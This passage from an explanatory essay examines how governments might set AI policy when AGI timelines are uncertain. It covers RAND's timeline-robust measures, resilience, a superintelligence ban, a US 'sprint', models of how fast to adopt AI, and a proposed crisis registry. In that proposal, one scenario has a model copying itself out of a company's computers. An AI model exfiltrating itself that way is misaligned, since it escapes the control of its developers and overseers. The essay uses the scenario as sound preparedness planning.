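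Staged contracts avoid some of this difficulty because the company never buys the surplus. Anthropic takes this approach when it reserves space first and orders chips later. Amazon staged its investment in Anthropic in a similar way. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports that Amazon paid $5 billion at once and made up to $20 billion more conditional on commercial milestones, while Anthropic pledged to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Anthropic grows less than expected, Amazon can withhold its later payments, but Anthropic's spending pledge remains.

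The right to order later can be worth a lot. Suppose delaying the chip order by a year reduces the spread of the demand forecast from 30 to 10. With costs of 3 and 1, the average cost of buying the wrong amount falls from 38.1 to 12.7, so a buyer should be willing to pay up to 25.4 for the delay, which is the option value of waiting. A buyer who already believes the spread is 10 expects to lose only 12.7 if she orders today, so she will not pay even half of what the delay is worth.

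## Government plans that do not depend on when AGI arrives

Governments can rely less on accurate AGI forecasts by starting with measures that would be worth having whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050. Similarly, a company can manage with a less accurate forecast of demand if it reserves data centre space now and orders the chips later. Sarma and colleagues tried to identify such government measures in their RAND review of AGI forecasting, published in early 2026.

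### Planning for scenarios

They rate the evidence from trends in computing power and investment as "high", along with the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate predictions of a particular year as "low", because nobody has a record of predicting AGI. They therefore advise governments to spend less time debating probabilities and to use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for. Defence planners already prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

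An accurate forecast can leave out a question that matters more for planning. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* how planners at a large mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures may have been accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether people would do that computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. A government that correctly predicted AGI's arrival in 2031 could make the same mistake if it had never considered who would control AGI.

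Language models wrote most of the RAND report's text, as its authors disclose. The researchers gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised the drafts over many rounds. They found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers. Each author reviewed every reference before publication. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction.

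The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, but models made by three of those companies drafted it. The checking also left at least one mismatch. One chapter gives the best model about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, while the next describes leading models as well below expert level on it. Readers can judge the report's arguments for themselves but should check its facts.

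### Different evidence for different policies

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful on any timeline from measures that depend on a particular timeline. The first group includes hiring technical experts, building the ability to test AI systems, tracking what AI can do, and maintaining forums for international talks. These should keep their value even if a new kind of AI replaces today's. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't.

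They also match each area of policy to its own kind of evidence.

| Policy | Evidence to act on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated dangerous capability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | None, since support should be continuous | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and starting is costly |
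| Jobs and training | Changes in employment, wages and productivity | Governments can measure these and adjust their response |

For security, they recommend that governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. For jobs, they allow a slower response but admit it could fail if AI suddenly replaced a wide range of office work. Better unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislation, so a government that waits for layoffs before starting will be too late to help the first people who lose their jobs.

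The same difficulty affects measures meant to work on any timeline. A testing institute that takes three years to staff will be nearly useless if AGI arrives in 2027, though it will be useful if AGI arrives in 2035. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and they advise starting at once with whatever is quickest. Their plan works well if AGI arrives later than expected, but much less well if it arrives earlier, which is more dangerous.

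### Can a catastrophe justify any precaution?

The usual argument for preparing now is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government isn't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and America may lose its competitive position. If it arrives in 2050 instead, the government will have hired experts and built testing laboratories earlier than it needed to, but it can still use them. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly argues that some ideas that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight.

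Sarma and colleagues object that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any precaution, because someone can defend every extra dollar of safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The downsides of preparing too much are also harder to see. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers, and severely limit defensive uses of AI. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result.

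What the simple argument leaves out is how much a particular measure would help. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives early, L the loss if the government is unprepared, r the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and c the measure's cost. The measure is worth having if

prL > c.

Suppose p is 10 percent and L is 1,000 units. A measure that prevents 2 percent of the loss (r) is worth 2 units, so a government should not spend 5 units on it, even though the possible loss is large. r could be negative if, for example, a licensing rule left one careless company in control of the best models. People will disagree about r, but they can often gather evidence on it, for example by running an exercise to see whether inspectors would notice a dangerous model.

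### Have the triggers been reached?

Sarma and colleagues write that planners who assume AGI is far away should revise that assumption if, for example, AI completes multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first had probably not happened by December 2026, at least not reliably. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and at the slower rate of improvement that Cotra considered, AI would by then succeed half the time on 35-hour tasks. If the 12-hour figure she started from had doubled every four months since March, it would be about 57 hours.

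The trigger doesn't specify a success rate, though, and how close AI is to meeting it depends on that rate. An AI that finishes one such project in ten has arguably shown that it can do one. If planners require success 80 percent of the time, AI is much further away, because in April it could manage only three-hour tasks at that rate.

The evidence on the second trigger is harder to interpret. Croucher (2026) reports in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for about three eight-hour workdays for every workday of a human employee. AI was doing three quarters of the work by that measure, but running time doesn't measure output. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in November that humans still supplied most of the judgment in AI research.

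METR's estimates for Anthropic can be used to roughly calculate how much of its research AI does. Suppose AI does a share f of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so automating half of it would double the pace. METR's central figures imply that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.72, which makes f about 42 percent. METR's 95 percent range gives 29 to 59 percent if the same share of the speed-up is credited to AI, and its most cautious assumptions give only 7 percent. The true share could be higher than any of these estimates, because a shortage of chips can slow research whether people or AI do the work. So nobody outside the companies can tell whether AI does more than half of the research, and the companies may not know either.

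Another of RAND's indicators has clearly moved. In early 2026 RAND listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level, and by September AI scored 94 percent on it. The economic indicators had moved much less. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that American growth has been about average and that unemployment is below five percent. Under RAND's scheme, a government would therefore revise its security policy now but wait for clearer signs before revising its labour policy.

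However, reaching a trigger may not change anything. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as trip wires, because AI has already passed milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. These milestones include passing professional examinations and quickly mastering tests that were meant to stay hard for years. They conclude that thresholds are too hard to specify, and the right response depends too much on circumstances, for governments to commit themselves in advance.

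The same history also suggests that governments are more likely to respond to a trigger if they have committed to doing so in advance. No government had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar examination, so it is not surprising that none did. On the Thames, planners had chosen their indicators and made an agency responsible for watching them, and they moved two deadlines as a result. A government could commit to a review without committing to its outcome. For example, it could require officials to report within 30 days of a trigger and ministers to publish a decision, even if the decision is to change nothing. This would prevent ministers from quietly ignoring the event.

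### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm from AI without relying on forecasts of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy slowly, because businesses have to build products around it and reorganize their work. They also reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can base its prices on past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but neither method works for AI. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often vary by orders of magnitude.

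Harford's article reports two forecasts that cannot both be right. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. AI forecasters in a project that Tetlock has joined put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2050 below 5 percent. Anything that killed everyone by 2036 would also have killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

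Narayanan and Kapoor would make society more resilient instead of estimating such numbers. A more resilient society is better able to limit harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, set up early warning systems, and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor call most of these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops.

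Kapoor and Narayanan distrust the main alternative, which is to restrict who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the basic techniques for building AI are widely known. They say that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to work. They compare this to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

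They also point out that defenders can benefit from dangerous tools. For years, automated programs have been far better at finding software flaws than any unaided person. Their makers released them freely, and they became an important part of computer security, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Resilience guards against giving the state lasting powers over research because of a false alarm, and it avoids depending on one barrier that could fail. The risk is that superintelligence might arrive when powerful AI is already in too many hands for anyone to control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and more competition, at least cautiously, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control and say governments should be ready to change course. Changing course would do little to control models whose weights are already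 public.

The proposal also depends on new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which governments have mostly failed to provide. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge these requirements and admit that the American government is bad at meeting them. If strengthening every hospital and power grid takes years, a government may need restrictions to gain time for the defences, even if they would delay attackers by only a few months.

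### Prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. One signatory said in Asia Times that the signatories were asking for a ban rather than the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023.

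A ban on superintelligence does not require a forecast of when it will arrive. If it is fifty years away, the ban forbids something nobody can do yet, and if it is two years away, the ban applies when its supporters think the world needs it. But regulators would still need to predict what a training run will produce. A company may not know beforehand that its next model will be superintelligent, so the legal limit has to be well below that level. How far below depends on how suddenly new abilities can appear.

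The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would decide that there was one. Doubt about whether there was a consensus would keep the ban in place, whereas under Anthropic's promise to pause, doubt about its lead lets development continue. If the rule required 90 percent of scientists to be convinced that superintelligence was safe and only 80 percent were, the ban would continue even if the 80 percent were right.

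The signatories want to avoid building a superintelligence that nobody can control, an error people might never be able to correct. They accept that humanity could go without the benefits of superintelligence for a long time, perhaps forever. Bostrom replies that people now alive will die of diseases it might have cured, an objection that is stronger against a ban without an end date than against a short pause. The supporters also need every country capable of building superintelligence to comply, because a country that secretly ignored the ban would have no competitors.

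### Sprinting

Croucher, an editor at Newsweek, argues that the United States should build faster at home, guard its chips more carefully, and use a wider lead to gain time for safety work. If AI is starting to do AI research, the country with the most chips can run the most automated researchers, which will help it build better AI. Croucher cites estimates from Epoch AI that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. He concludes that delay could waste an advantage that would otherwise grow.

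Suppose China reaches every level of capability six months after America. If capability doubles once a year, American AI is about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese AI at any moment. If it doubles every three months, American AI is four times as capable. The lead is six months in both cases, but America can do more with it in the second. The lead becomes permanent only if America uses the larger gap to stop China from catching up, or if China lacks the chips to follow the same path. Croucher accepts part of this when he writes that a lead of months compounds only while the inputs stay lopsided.

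The sprint is meant to prevent a permanent loss of the lead, but it risks bringing dangerous AI sooner, when researchers know less about how to control it. Croucher hopes to reduce that risk by using some of the lead for safety work. This means slowing down at some point, and a government that fears permanent defeat may never consider its lead large enough. China may also respond by speeding up, which would leave both countries with less time. In September, Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence and urged the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day.

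| Proposal | Error it guards against | Error it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's adaptive plan | Betting everything on one arrival date | Having too little ready if AGI arrives within a year or two |
| Resilience | Lasting restrictions because of a false alarm | Superintelligence in too many hands to control |
| Prohibition | Building a superintelligence nobody can control | Forgoing its benefits for years, perhaps for good |
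| Sprint | Losing the lead permanently | Reaching dangerous AI with less knowledge of safety |

The sprint depends most on when AGI arrives. If AI cannot soon improve itself, America's lead will not compound, and the country will have taken extra risks for an ordinary commercial advantage.

### Why a better technology might spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is very damaging. If it does, sectors that have not adopted it are safe, and some that have can switch back, but others are stuck with the damage.

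Let O be what a sector would produce with the old technology and N what it would produce with the new one, growing at rates gO and gN. In the simplest version of the model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μλη [O/(ρ − gO) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gN)].

The left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The brackets contain what a stuck sector would lose over all future years. It would give up the old technology's output and suffer damage of δ times the new technology's output, which the remaining output would only partly offset. Society discounts the future at rate ρ.

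Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the chance of one. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a 20 percent chance of disaster and assume a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to appear. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

They assume that the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, that damages range from one to five times a sector's output, that half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, and that both technologies start out equally productive. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Applying the rule year by year also gives the earlier dates.

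| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 percent a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8 percent a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The better technology should start spreading sooner but finish later. It soon offers a large enough gain to justify using it where it can do little harm. But its damage would grow faster, and with a discount rate of 4 percent, the future damage counts for far more. Lasting net damage is divided by ρ − gN, which is 0.014 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, so each unit weighs seven times as much in the second. A delay of a few years matters less by comparison, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

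Private firms will move faster than this if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government that knew the damages well enough could correct the firms' choices by taxing each sector differently. A simpler rule would let firms adopt the technology freely where it can do little harm and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until its risks are better known.

### What the result depends on

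The case for adopting a better technology more slowly depends on damages that are large and grow with its capability. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Faster adoption may also be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values for their model, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than advice.

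Two other assumptions limit the model's use as an argument for a pause. First, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so slow adoption never slows research. In reality, AI companies fund much of their research with revenue from customers. Second, the model includes no rival country that might adopt the technology first. The model therefore supports keeping AI out of some sectors for longer, but is of little help in deciding whether to stop training new models.

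The assumption that time alone reveals the danger is just as important. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society discovers harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, the more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second.

Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 per period but does damage of 40 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. The best share of the economy to start with is then:

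| Chance that AI is harmful | If use teaches nothing | If use reveals harm and people can stop | If use reveals harm but people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | All | All | 69 percent |
| 27 percent | None | All | 45 percent |
| 35 percent | None | All | None |
| 40 percent | None | None | None |

If the chance of harm is 35 percent, adopting AI everywhere loses 4 on average in the first period. The 65 percent chance that it proves safe makes the second period worth 0.9 × 0.65 × 10 = 5.85, which exceeds that loss, so the experiment is worthwhile. When people cannot stop using AI, someone who thinks harm fairly unlikely should hold back a little, whereas someone slightly more pessimistic, who would otherwise refuse AI altogether, should try it in part of the economy.

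Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how people find out that AI is dangerous. Each side could be right about different dangers. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone make a poison, but it may take years of ordinary use to learn how chatbots affect schoolchildren. Gans notes that laboratory tests may miss how people change their behaviour once a technology is widespread. A government could therefore let people quickly try uses of AI that they can easily stop, and require laboratory evidence before allowing uses that are harder to stop.

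### How far robust methods have got

A government that cannot choose between such models could test its policies under all of them, as the Colorado River analysts did with their sources of river flows. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making for this purpose. Mengesha thinks AI companies' safety policies are good at controlling one company's releases but cover too little of what everyone should do if prevention fails.

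The remedy, so far only a proposal, is a public registry of responses to possible crises. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers. Companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Some participants might post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The registry would address RAND's worry about trip wires better than a list of indicators does, but Mengesha expects companies to resist because a written plan limits their freedom later.

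Other work is closer to ordinary scenario planning. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, against which governments can test their policies. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and suggests that many proposals fail this test. RAND runs crisis exercises, which Girven describes as a way to find blind spots before a real emergency. These methods are useful and fairly cheap, but a handful of stories can't show how often a policy fails or which combination of conditions causes the failure.

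Some researchers have begun to use computers to choose policies, or to argue more formally for robust ones. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to search for sets of policies that balance harm reduction, cost and public opinion. Members of the public imagined the harms and judged how much each policy would help, so the results measure perceived benefits. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies should choose rules that hold up across several AI futures. It notes that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, treats its AI scenarios as plausible futures without giving them probabilities. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of online articles, teaches the field's modelling methods to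 AI governance researchers.

None of these works does for AGI what the Bureau of Reclamation did for the Colorado. The main obstacle is that people who disagree about AI policy have no shared model of how a licensing law or a pause would change what AI companies and China do, whereas the states on the Colorado had agreed on a model of how water moves through the river. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about these effects. The number of futures is a smaller obstacle. Five uncertain factors with three values each, such as the arrival date, the difficulty of controlling AI, the size of the American lead, the speed of improvement and how well governments can enforce rules, make only 243 combinations, which a computer could run in seconds.

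Analysts could begin with a narrower question that depends more on things they can count, such as how much computing power China would have in each of the next ten years under different export rules. They could base their estimates on the number of chips, though they would still have to guess how Beijing would respond.
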